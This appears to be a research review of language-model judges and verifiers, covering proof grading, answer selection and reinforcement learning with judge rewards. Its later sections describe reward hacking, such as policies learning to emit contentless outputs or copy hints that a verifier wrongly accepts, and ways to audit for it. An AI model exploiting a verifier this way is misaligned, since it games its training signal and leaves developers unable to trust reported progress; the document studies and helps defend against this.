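The other collections contain errors that models made while trying to solve a problem. Ospanov and colleagues instead inserted errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each proof, they chose a target grade at random and added errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, that would lower the grade to the target under the marking scheme.

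With the reference solution and marking scheme, none of the 14 models tested reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, while the two experts reached 0.76 with each other. Without these documents, the best model reached 0.53. A few small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B (both 2025), did better without them, because they could not follow the reference solution and made up details.

Inserted errors may be unusually hard to see because the surrounding text comes from a good proof. One comparison across studies supports this. Given both documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a root-mean-square error (which gives extra weight to large misses) of 1.70 points on ProofBench. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, given the same kinds of documents and ProofGrader's prompt, had an error of 2.51 points on Trojan-Bench and graded too generously. The mix of grades may also explain part of the difference, since most ProofBench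 proofs earned low marks, and a judge can give a hopeless proof a low mark without finding a subtle flaw.

In Ospanov and colleagues' own method, MABGrader, the model first writes a justification for each of the eight possible grades, from 0 to 7. Then, in each of 16 rounds, it rates how fair one of these justifications is. A standard rule for "multi-armed bandit" problems, which involve dividing a limited number of trials among several options, picks the grade to examine in each round. The rule favours grades whose justifications have been rated fair or that the model has seldom examined. Every grade gets at least one round, so only eight rounds remain for the plausible ones.

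| Model | One grading, ProofGrader's prompt | Majority of 16, ProofGrader's prompt | MABGrader, 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The paper's headline gain of 26.4% in weighted kappa is the average relative improvement over the middle column, and the strongest judge did not improve. MABGrader needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it cannot grade proofs of new results. With only 48 proofs of six problems, the gap between 0.66 and the experts' 0.76 could be due to chance, but the gaps for the weaker judges are too wide to be explained that way.

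### Are cheap judges good enough?

Naik and colleagues and Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, reached different answers to this question.

Naik and colleagues compared two frontier models, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open ones on IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and a third set of olympiad proofs. The judges saw only the problem and the proof. A proof counted as correct only if experts had given it 7 out of 7. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were up to 25 percentage points less likely to return the same verdict three times in a row.

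Almost all of the accuracy gap came from the smaller models accepting flawed proofs, an error the paper calls a "false negative". Their false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher on average, while the two groups' false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points.

The prompt mattered as much as the model. A strict prompt that required a step-by-step check brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject many valid proofs and cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points.

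No single prompt worked well enough, so Naik and colleagues had an AI coding agent search for a set of complementary ones. In its first search, the agent found 12 prompts that together let gpt-oss-120b find the actual error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 for the strictest prompt alone. Judges using these prompts rejected too many valid proofs, so the agent ran a second search for a voting scheme that balanced accepting flawed proofs against rejecting valid ones. The resulting judge makes 12 calls, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it.

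On ProofBench, the vote raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its rate of identical verdicts from 76.8% to 92.0%, about level with the frontier models. The agent had tuned the vote on other proofs and with another model, so the tuning alone does not explain the improvement. But the small model used 12 calls per verdict while the frontier models used one, and a vote might improve them too.

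Grayzel gave each judge a reference proof and a general four-level rubric, but not the problem's own marking scheme, and counted a grade of 6 or 7 as a pass. The table covers 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. The acceptance and rejection rates follow from the accuracy, F1 and kappa that Grayzel reports.

| Judge | Accuracy | True acceptance | True rejection | Cost of 200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
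| gpt-oss-120b | 87.5% | 91% | 86% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 79% | 89% | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 93% | 83% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | 95% | 80% | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 91% | 75% | $0.71 |
| Rejecting every proof | 71.5% | 0% | 100% | $0 |

The two best cheap judges were statistically no worse than the frontier models, and gpt-oss-120b cost about a hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.7. The 87.5% score for gpt-oss-120b was the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%, but the conclusion also holds for the average.

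Grayzel found no single best judge among three cheap models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked first on the full benchmark of 1,000 proofs but last on ProofBench, where Gemma-4-31B ranked first. The effect of combining the three judges was more stable. On the full benchmark, 85.5% of the proofs that all three accepted deserved to pass, compared with 74.4% of those that a majority accepted. But the unanimous rule accepted 77.7% of the proofs that deserved to pass, compared with 91.2% under the majority rule.

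Some of the remaining errors come from the grading scale. Grayzel's judges could only give grades of 0, 1, 6 or 7. Of the 45 proofs that all three judges wrongly passed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5, which the judges had to round up to a pass or down to 1.

Grayzel attributes the disagreement with Naik and colleagues to the reference proof, which spares a weak judge some of the work. The ProofBench results show that weak judges can catch up when they get more help, but most of that improvement came from the marking scheme, which Grayzel withheld. In the Open Proof Corpus, a reference solution raised the accuracy of the weakest judge tested with one by 4.7 points and left GPT-5's unchanged, which fits Grayzel's explanation, but the effect is small. Reasoning effort may also matter, since gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 72% to 84% between its lowest and highest settings in Grayzel's exploratory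 sample. Neither Grayzel nor Naik and colleagues ran the same judges with and without a reference, so the cause of the disagreement remains uncertain.

A cheap judge that does well on olympiad proofs may do poorly on others. With Grayzel's references, gpt-oss-120b rejected 86% of the proofs that experts had failed. It rejected 38.7% on VerifierBench, which has harder mathematics, no references, and proofs chosen because they are hard to judge. More expensive judges are not reliably better. On VerifierBench, Claude Opus 4.8 did no better than gpt-oss-120b, and the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5.

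## Does a judge help choose the best of several answers?

A judge that chooses among several answers to one question only has to rank a right answer above the wrong ones, so it doesn't need a reliable pass mark. But each extra answer is another chance for the judge to score a wrong one too highly. If a judge would pass 15% of wrong answers, and its errors are independent, at least one of ten wrong answers will pass about 80% of the time.

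A judge that chooses among N answers can be compared with a perfect selector and a majority vote. A perfect selector picks a correct answer whenever the N answers include one, so no judge can score higher. A majority vote picks the most common final answer without a judge, but it only works where a program can check whether two answers match, which rules out proofs and most code.

### Scores, tournaments and reading together

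| Method | Judge calls for N answers | Calls for 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Read all the answers together | 1 | 1 |
| Knockout tournament | N − 1 | 15 |
| Score each answer once | N | 16 |
| Swiss tournament, two comparisons per answer | 2N | 32 |
| Compare every pair | N(N − 1)/2 | 120 |

Having the judge read all the answers together takes the least compute, but 16 long proofs may be too much for a model to compare carefully. Scoring each answer separately produces many ties. In a knockout, one bad verdict can eliminate the right answer. If only one of 16 answers is right and the judge picks it in 85% of comparisons, it gets through all four rounds only 52% of the time. Comparing every pair tolerates a few bad verdicts, but the compute required grows quickly with the number of answers.

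In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models judge their own answers in a Swiss tournament, a format used in chess that repeatedly pairs competitors with similar results so far. The judge marks both answers in a pair from 1 to 10, and each comparison is weighted by the gap between the marks divided by 9, with a small minimum. An answer that wins one comparison 9–3 and loses another 5–6 therefore has a weighted win rate of 0.67/(0.67 + 0.11), or 86%. This method beat scoring each answer separately by up to 10% on code and mathematics. They also tested a rival approach in which the model repeatedly merges several answers into new ones. On coding problems, each round of merging reduced the number of problems with at least one right answer.

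### JETTS and the share of possible gain

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, introduced JETTS, a benchmark that measures how much a judge improves another model's results. For each question, the model writes one "greedy" answer, taking the most probable token each time, and nine random samples. The judge picks one of the ten. Its score is the share of the possible gain that it recovers:

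share = (judge's result − greedy result) / (perfect selector's result − greedy result)

A judge gets a negative score if the answers it chooses do worse than the greedy answer. Random choice averaged −0.19, because sampled answers tend to be worse than greedy ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, code and instruction following. The best, Skywork-Critic-70B (2024), recovered 18% of the possible gain on average. Its 8B version recovered 4%, although the two were only about 4 points apart on RewardBench. Most judges made code results worse. No judge reliably beat a majority vote on the two mathematics sets where one was possible. Comparing pairs usually worked better than rating answers from 1 to 5, because judges often gave the top mark to several of the ten answers, and sometimes to all of them.

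JETTS also tested whether judges could guide a solution line by line, and a 7B process reward model did this better than every judge. It then tested whether the judges' critiques helped a model revise its answer. Revision never clearly beat both the greedy answer and choosing among ten answers.

Xu and colleagues later ran FARE on JETTS, comparing every pair of answers without written critiques. The table shows the results for answers by Llama-3.1-8B (Meta, July 2024).

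| Benchmark | Greedy | FARE-8B | FARE-20B | Perfect selector | Share recovered, 8B | Share recovered, 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 24.70 | 35.73 | 50.83 | 53.47 | 38% | 91% |
| CHAMP (mathematics) | 29.26 | 34.07 | 44.07 | 60.00 | 16% | 48% |
| MBPP+ (code) | 54.50 | 59.79 | 68.78 | 76.46 | 24% | 65% |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 31.67 | 34.82 | 41.84 | 56.84 | 13% | 40% |

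On MATH, FARE-20B gained 26.13 of a possible 28.77 points, or 91%. On BigCodeBench it gained 10.17 of 25.17, or 40%.

The MATH result probably overstates FARE's ability. Its training data includes examples built from the MATH dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote some of the answers in such examples. The researchers screened out overlapping test problems, but FARE had still been trained on similar problems and on this model's mistakes. When FARE-20B and its starting model, gpt-oss-20B, both wrote critiques, FARE-20B recovered 87% of the possible gain on MATH and gpt-oss-20B only 18%. On CHAMP, which is not in the training data, the figures were much closer, at 42% and 22%. Xu and colleagues also don't compare FARE with a majority vote, which would have been harder to beat on MATH than the greedy answer.

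Small judges often fail to help strong models. FARE-8B improved Llama-3.1-8B's results on all six mathematics and code benchmarks, but with three larger models, the answers it chose scored worse than the greedy answers in 5 of 18 cases. On CHAMP, it lowered the score of Qwen2.5-32B (Alibaba, September 2024) from 75.19 to 70.00. FARE-20B improved every result, but sometimes only slightly. With answers by Qwen2.5-72B, it achieved only 18% of the possible gain on BigCodeBench.

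### More answers or more judging?

Judging takes computation that could have produced more answers. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measure the total cost in units of one answer:

cost = S × (1 + λV)

Here S is the number of answers, V is the number of judgments per answer, and λ is the length of a judgment relative to an answer. The trained judge wrote critiques up to twice as long as the answers, so λ was 2.

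Suppose the budget is 72 units and a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts.

| Answers | Judgments of each | Chance that at least one answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0 | 98% |
| 24 | 1 | 71% |
| 8 | 4 | 34% |

With eight answers, even a perfect judge would succeed only 34% of the time, because otherwise none of the eight is right. With 72 answers, a right answer can be present and still lose a majority vote. If the model gives the same wrong answer in 20% of attempts, that answer will nearly always win. A judge therefore helps most when the right answer is present but rare.

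Singhi and colleagues compared a judge with majority voting on 128 MATH problems, using Llama-3.1-8B to write the answers and a fine-tuned copy to judge them. The judge did better when both methods had the same number of answers, but voting did better when both had the same small amount of computation. The judge needed 8 times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%, which is at most about five problems. The reasoning model QwQ-32B (Alibaba, March 2025) showed the same pattern on a harder contest, though it needed only 4 times as much computation to match voting.

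Judging helped most on hard problems. When Llama-3.1-8B attempted the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, the judge almost doubled the best result from voting but used 256 times as much compute. As the compute budget grows, the number of answers should rise faster than the number of judgments per answer. According to the researchers' fitted curves, the best use of 16 times as much compute is to generate about 4.9 times as many answers and judge each one about 2.9 times as often.

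In October 2025, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues replied with a judging method that uses much less compute. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, they trained a 1.5B scalar verifier, which outputs a score without writing any text. Scoring 32 answers added 2% to the compute used to generate them, while having the generative judge Heimdall check each answer once took over 50% more compute than generating them.

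The scalar verifier is too weak to choose alone, so Montgomery and colleagues combine it with the vote by adding up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. Suppose six solutions to x² = 5x get these scores:

| Final answer | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7 |
| x = 0 or x = 5 | 0.6, 0.5 | 1.1 |
| x = 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A plain vote gives x = 5, choosing the answer with the highest single score gives x = 0, and the weighted vote gives the correct pair of roots.

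On the 2025 AIME, single answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (January 2025) were right 51.9% of the time. With 32 answers per problem, the verifier's top choice scored 60.8%, a plain vote 66.6% and the weighted vote 68.8%. The contest has only 30 problems, so the weighted vote beat the plain vote by less than one problem, but it also won on three other benchmarks. The paper's headline lead of 15.3 points over Heimdall, a generative judge, is for a single time budget of 13.8 minutes. At 15.7 minutes, a similar hybrid leads by 2.8 points, and with enough computation Heimdall overtakes it.

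### A tournament followed by scoring

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2025) combines two of the selection methods. A knockout first removes most of the candidates, and the judge then scores each remaining one many times. Cutting 256 proofs to 16 takes 240 comparisons, and judging each of the 16 proofs 32 times takes another 512 calls. Judging all 256 proofs 32 times would take 8,192 calls.

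With gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, August 2025) as both solver and judge, the combination correctly answered every 2025 AIME problem in all eight runs. On one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, it selected a correct proof half the time, while a simpler tournament never did, but one problem is little evidence about proofs. On two larger sets, neither scoring nor comparing every pair was consistently better. One of these sets had only 29 problems, and 15 of those had no correct proof to choose.

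Mahdavi and colleagues also examined what judges learn from training. They suspected that judges can score well on some proof benchmarks by attending to style, because a tiny classifier given only a numerical summary of each text scored 75.3% on the Open Proof Corpus, above Claude Sonnet 4 (70.6%). So they added a second test using solutions to 19 hard problems with known final answers. Half of the solutions were correct.

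The next table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba, July 2025) with three grading prompts, and after reinforcement learning on the Open Proof Corpus. Each verdict is the majority of five judgments. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct.

| Prompt | Proofs: precision | Proofs: true acceptance | Final answers: precision | Final answers: true acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
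| General | 18.3 | 99.9 | 58.2 | 74.9 |
| Open Proof Corpus | 22.9 | 100.0 | 60.4 | 67.4 |
| Strict olympiad | 57.6 | 87.1 | 64.9 | 15.5 |
| Open Proof Corpus, after training | 54.0 | 94.6 | 62.6 | 17.2 |
| Strict olympiad, after training | 49.7 | 95.8 | 66.3 | 22.7 |

Before training, changing the prompt more than tripled precision on proofs. Training nearly removed the difference between prompts and more than doubled precision with the Open Proof Corpus prompt. But on final answers, precision rose by only about two points, which is within the noise.

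The trained judge did accept far fewer wrong answers. Since half the solutions were right, we can infer that its false acceptance rate with the Open Proof Corpus prompt fell from about 44% to 10%. But its acceptance rate for right answers fell almost as steeply, so it had become stricter without getting much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that it had learned to spot missing justifications more than mathematical errors. Some of the right answers it rejected may have had bad reasoning, in which case rejecting them wasn't a mistake.

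### Using the probabilities behind a score

A judge that gives two answers the same mark may still be less certain about one of them. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use that information. Before a model writes a mark, it assigns a probability to each possible one, and the method takes the average mark weighted by these probabilities:

expected score = Σ p(mark) × mark

Suppose a judge marks two programs from 1 to 5.

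| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely mark | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 5 | 4.60 |
| Program B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 5 | 4.25 |

An ordinary judge reports a tie, but A has the higher expected score. The full method uses a 20-point scale and averages over repeated judgments and three criteria: whether the work meets the requirements, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs show errors.

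In one case, an agent had to speed up a database query, and only one of its two attempts checked the new query against the original database. Over 100 repetitions, the ordinary 5-point judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied the two 88 times. Breaking the ties at random would have raised its total to about 56. Expected scores ranked the correct attempt higher 69 times on the 5-point scale and 77 times on the 20-point scale. The 20-point expected scores ranked the wrong attempt higher the other 23 times, which the ordinary judge never did.

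Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google, 2025) was the judge in two coding tests. One was Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. GPT-5.5 (2026) solved 83.1% of them with one attempt and 86.5% when the judge chose among five attempts, a gain of three tasks. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so the judge achieved 38% of the possible gain.

On SWE-bench Verified, the judge chose among attempts by three models, and the attempts it chose solved 78.2% of the tasks. The best of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, November 2025), solved 76.8% on its own, and a perfect selector would have solved 84.4%. The judge therefore achieved 18% of the possible gain over always using Claude.

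An older, smaller model helped stronger ones here, unlike most small judges on JETTS. Its task may have been easier, because it had the full record of each attempt, including error messages and command output.

### When repeated judging stops helping

Mahdavi and colleagues found that choosing among proofs improved with more judgments of each proof, up to about 32, and then levelled off. In Kwok and colleagues' tests on pairs of attempts, accuracy rose from 74.7% with one judgment to 77.5% with 16. Accuracy was 78.3% when the three criteria were combined, which suggests that asking different questions can help at least as much as repeating one.

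Voting can even lower accuracy. With 32 votes, both FARE judges were slightly less accurate on pairs of MBPP+ programs. Voting makes the verdict a judge usually gives on a pair more likely to be the final one, even when that verdict is wrong. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on half of the pairs and 40% of the time on the rest. One judgment is right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 32 is almost always right on the first half but only about 12% of the time on the second, so accuracy drops to about 56%.

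The same limit affects strong judges on hard problems, as it affected the unanimity rule for proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 (August 2025) judge 48 proofs that gpt-oss-120b wrote for two hard olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Taking the majority of five judgments did not fix this, nor did including a correct solution in the prompt.

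## What happens when a model is trained on a judge's verdicts?

A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of answers, so a blind spot that affects one answer in a thousand barely lowers the score. In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdicts determine which answers the policy writes more often. If the policy happens to write an answer that falls in the blind spot, the reward makes similar answers more common. The judge then makes more mistakes, even though it has not changed.

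### Gains from more accurate verdicts

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base (Alibaba, September 2024) with GRPO on questions from mathematics, chemistry and other subjects, using FARE to reward its answers. FARE compared each answer with a reference answer. A match earned 1 point, minus up to 0.5 if its length differed from the reference's, and a response with no readable answer earned −0.5. The table shows the trained model's average score on six tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The approximate figures are calculated from the paper's percentages.

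| Verifier used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| String matching | about 39.6 |
| General-Verifier | about 41.3 |
| FARE-8B | about 43.1 |
| FARE-20B | 45.2 |

The paper reports that FARE-20B improved performance "from 34.3 to 45.2" but does not define the first number. It is probably the model's score before training, since training with string matching gives a score more than five points higher. The reported 14.1% gain is over string matching and equals about 5.6 points, so string matching alone probably achieved about half of the total improvement.

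Huang and colleagues trained the same base model on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, and measured its average score on six mathematics tests. Rewards from the rule-based checker Math-Verify raised the average from 41.0 to 55.0. They then had a small general model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (January 2025), recheck the answers that the rules rejected. This model misses about half of the right answers sent to it, but adding it still raised the average to 57.3. Training took 25.7% longer.

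### A more accurate judge that failed in training

To improve the small judge, Huang and colleagues next fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o (OpenAI, May 2024). On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it recovered 62% of the right answers, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. But it did worse than before as a source of rewards. The table gives the best result from each training run.

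| Judge added to Math-Verify | Trained on DeepScaleR, mathematics average | Trained on Skywork-OR1, mathematics average | Trained on general science, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training of the policy | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| None (rules only) | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Untrained 1.5B model | 57.3 | – | – |
| General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

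Because these are the best results, they don't show what happened later in the runs. Huang and colleagues therefore compared the judge with an oracle, GPT-4o, whose verdicts they treated as correct. At each checkpoint, the policy answered 1,000 training questions and GPT-4o graded the answers. If the judge and GPT-4o award similar average rewards, the policy is probably improving as the reward suggests. On DeepScaleR, the two averages stayed close for about 450 steps. Then the fine-tuned judge's reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's fell steeply, and the policy's test scores collapsed. The rewards diverged in the same way after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on general science.

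The policy had hacked the reward by producing outputs with no mathematical content that the judge marked as matching the reference. The judge had been trained on genuine attempts at an answer, so it was probably unprepared for such outputs.

Xu and colleagues report no comparison of this kind for FARE. They also trained for only 120 steps, whereas every failure in Huang and colleagues' runs came after 200 steps or more. Their results show that FARE gives useful rewards over a short run, but don't show whether it would keep doing so over a long one.

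### Verdicts with and without reasoning

Huang and colleagues then tested many judges on 13 kinds of empty or misleading answer to 471 problems. Fine-tuning had made the small judge easier to fool in some ways. One kind of answer fooled it 21.7% of the time before fine-tuning and 35.0% after. Larger models were usually harder to fool, but specialising in mathematics seemed to make them more vulnerable. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the false answers and its mathematics version accepted 12.0%.

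The two xVerify models, which return a verdict without written reasoning, were among the hardest to fool. In the main categories, no kind of false answer succeeded more than 1.1% of the time. Huang and colleagues used the 3B version in a further DeepScaleR run, and its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Training did not collapse, and the policy scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME contest near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that judges that answer immediately are harder to fool because they produce no reasoning that misleading text can steer towards the wrong verdict.

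That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because xVerify also learned from different data. General-Verifier, which writes out its reasoning, accepted up to 28.5% of one kind of false answer, yet the policies trained with it did well. A judge's weakness does not harm training until the policy learns to exploit it, and a stronger policy, or one trained for longer, might have done so.

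### Random errors and repeatable ones

Researchers disagree about how much error a judge can make before training suffers. One side points to experiments with random errors. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026), models trained with verifier error rates of up to 20% scored within one point of a model trained without errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) puts the tolerated error rate in the same experiments at 15%.

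A short calculation shows why random errors do so little damage. If a judge accepts right answers with probability a and rejects wrong ones with probability r, a right answer earns a on average and a wrong one earns 1 − r. The difference is

a − (1 − r) = a + r − 1

which is Youden's J. With a = 0.9 and r = 0.8, right answers earn 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. The advantage of being right is 0.7 instead of 1, so learning is slower, but it still moves in the right direction. The argument requires every wrong answer to have the same chance of acceptance.

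Real judges often make the same mistake every time they see the same kind of answer. Suppose a policy can either attempt the problem, which gives a right answer 70% of the time, or use a trick that is always wrong but that the judge always accepts. The judge makes no other mistakes, so the average reward is 0.7 for an attempt and 1 for the trick. Each round of training multiplies the frequency of each approach by its average reward, then rescales the two frequencies so that they add up to 100%. At first, the policy uses the trick 1% of the time.

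| Round | Use of the trick | Average reward | Answers actually right | Wrong answers the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 70% | 69% | 97% |
| 5 | 6% | 72% | 66% | 83% |
| 10 | 26% | 78% | 52% | 46% |
| 15 | 68% | 90% | 22% | 12% |
| 20 | 93% | 98% | 5% | 2% |

At the start, this judge accepts every right answer and rejects 97% of wrong ones, so it would do very well on a benchmark. By round 20 it rejects only 2% of wrong answers, because nearly all of them are now the kind it misses. If the judge had instead accepted a random 3% of wrong answers, the trick would have earned an average reward of about 0.03 and died out.

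The example assumes that the policy can't improve its honest attempts. If it learned to get them all right, both approaches would earn 1, so neither would gain on the other.

### When accepted errors stay rare

That last case resembles a standard theoretical result, which supports the view that training inherits errors without making them worse. Developers often add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model π₀. The ideal policy for a question x then gives each answer y a probability proportional to

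π₀(y | x) × exp(reward / β)

A judge that accepts two answers gives them the same reward, so training on its verdicts doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a wrong one 4% of the time, and the judge accepts both but rejects everything else. Training that removes every rejected answer raises these to about 91% and 9%.

Zhang found a similar result in code. He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B (2024) on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, having fixed the design and main analyses in advance. He rewarded one group of models for passing the benchmark's original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Each group had five training runs of 400 steps. He then scored both groups on new tasks using the larger test sets.

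The group with the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training but did only 0.20 points worse on new tasks (90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse). The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. For 9 of the 11 most persistent kinds of error, among programs that passed the weak tests, the untrained models produced the same wrong output at least as often as the trained ones, so training seems to have preserved old mistakes without teaching new ones.

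However, both groups improved by only about two points on the new tasks, so a loss of 0.74 points would be over a third of the benefit of training. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

### When they spread

Other studies found that training made the errors a verifier accepts more common. Li and colleagues propose that the outcome depends on how many problems accept the same wrong answer. They tested this on a tiny model with 101,706 parameters, which learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right product and one wrong number. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong number, from one to all 64, while keeping the verifier's total number of errors constant.

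Before training, about 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong number, training cut this share to 2.5% and the model's accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong number, the share after training averaged 16.0% and accuracy was 84.0%. The ten runs with a shared wrong number ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median below the starting level. With a learning rate three times as high, however, the share rose in every run, by an average of 60 points. GRPO with sampled answers also produced a large rise.

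The cause is that one set of parameters serves all the problems, so an update on one problem changes the answers to others. Let V be the average reward, and let u be the share of problems that accept a certain wrong answer. Where the verifier accepts it, the answer earns 1 − V more than average. Where the verifier rejects it, the answer earns V less than average. If the model gives this answer equally often on every problem, the overall push is

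u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

An answer accepted on half of the problems therefore gains while the average reward is below 50% and loses once the average rises above that. An answer accepted on only one problem almost always loses, because the other 63 problems push it down. The formula covers only one of several influences on the model, so it indicates the direction of change but not the final result. As a check, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, and the effect of sharing disappeared.

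This might explain the disagreement. The wrong programs in Zhang's study pass the weak tests of one task, whereas a trick such as editing the test file works on every task. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it on a real language model.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show how severe the damage can be in a language model when the shortcut is always available. If p is the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q is the share of those that are wrong, the share of all answers that are both accepted and right is

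p(1 − q)

If the share of answers a verifier accepts rises from 60% to 80%, but the share of those accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 50%, reward improves while the share of right answers falls from 48% to 40%. In one experiment, Qwen2-0.5B (Alibaba, 2024) had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint was enough to pass. The researchers first taught the model to produce a mixture of right answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were right.

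The task was built to make hacking easy, and half of the accepted examples in the initial mixture were hacks. In simpler simulations by Moya and colleagues, the outcome depended on how many of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. Accuracy fell from the outset when half were wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and kept improving for the whole recorded run when 10% were wrong.

### Rubric scores as rewards

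A judge that marks responses against a rubric must give a verdict on every criterion, which multiplies the number of verdicts training requires. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether small models could supply these verdicts. They used science questions, and those in the set for testing judges had 6 to 11 criteria each.

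In their best method, a Qwen3 model (Alibaba, April 2025) reads the question, the response and one criterion without generating any text. A small classifier called a probe then turns the model's internal state into a probability that the response meets the criterion. Only the probe needs training. For the reward judge, the researchers trained it on 500 responses labelled by GPT-4o, at a cost of about $2.43.

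They then trained the same policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, with each of five judges. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed set of responses and GPT-4o's score for the resulting policy. Agreement is measured by macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight.

| Judge | Agreement on fixed responses | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 0.232 |
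| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model writing a verdict | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o, but the policy trained with it was the worst. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave more extreme scores. Responses to the same question would then often receive almost the same reward, leaving GRPO little to learn from. A judge used for training needs to separate good attempts from slightly better ones, and yes-or-no agreement does not measure that ability.

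The 1.7B probe also needed 2.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25 hours for the 8B model that wrote verdicts. The whole training run was only about a fifth shorter with the probe, because judging ran in parallel and the policy still had to write its responses.

The quality comparison is biased towards the probes, because GPT-4o both labelled their training data and scored the final policies. A policy trained with a probe may have learned GPT-4o's preferences in addition to better science. Two checks did not rely on GPT-4o. The 1.7B probe's policy scored 38.8% on the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond, up from 33.5% before training, and members of the research team preferred its responses to the untrained policy's in 72 of 100 blind comparisons. But neither check included the policy trained by the 8B model, so the probe's lead over that policy, 0.643 to 0.594, rests on GPT-4o's scores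 alone.

### Detecting and limiting reward hacking

The rewards alone cannot reveal the problem. Moya and colleagues prove that a record of questions, answers and verdicts looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, because the verifier treats both alike. To tell the two cases apart, a monitor needs some other information about correctness, which can be as basic as knowing that a string of random characters is not a solution.

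Audits by a separate judge are the best-tested way to detect these failures. Huang and colleagues' audit exposed every failure in their runs, though it graded only 1,000 answers at each checkpoint, while each training step produced 8,192. A sample of 1,000 is easily large enough to detect a 20-point gap between the two judges, but it could miss a gap of one or two points. The auditor also has to make different mistakes from the judge it checks.

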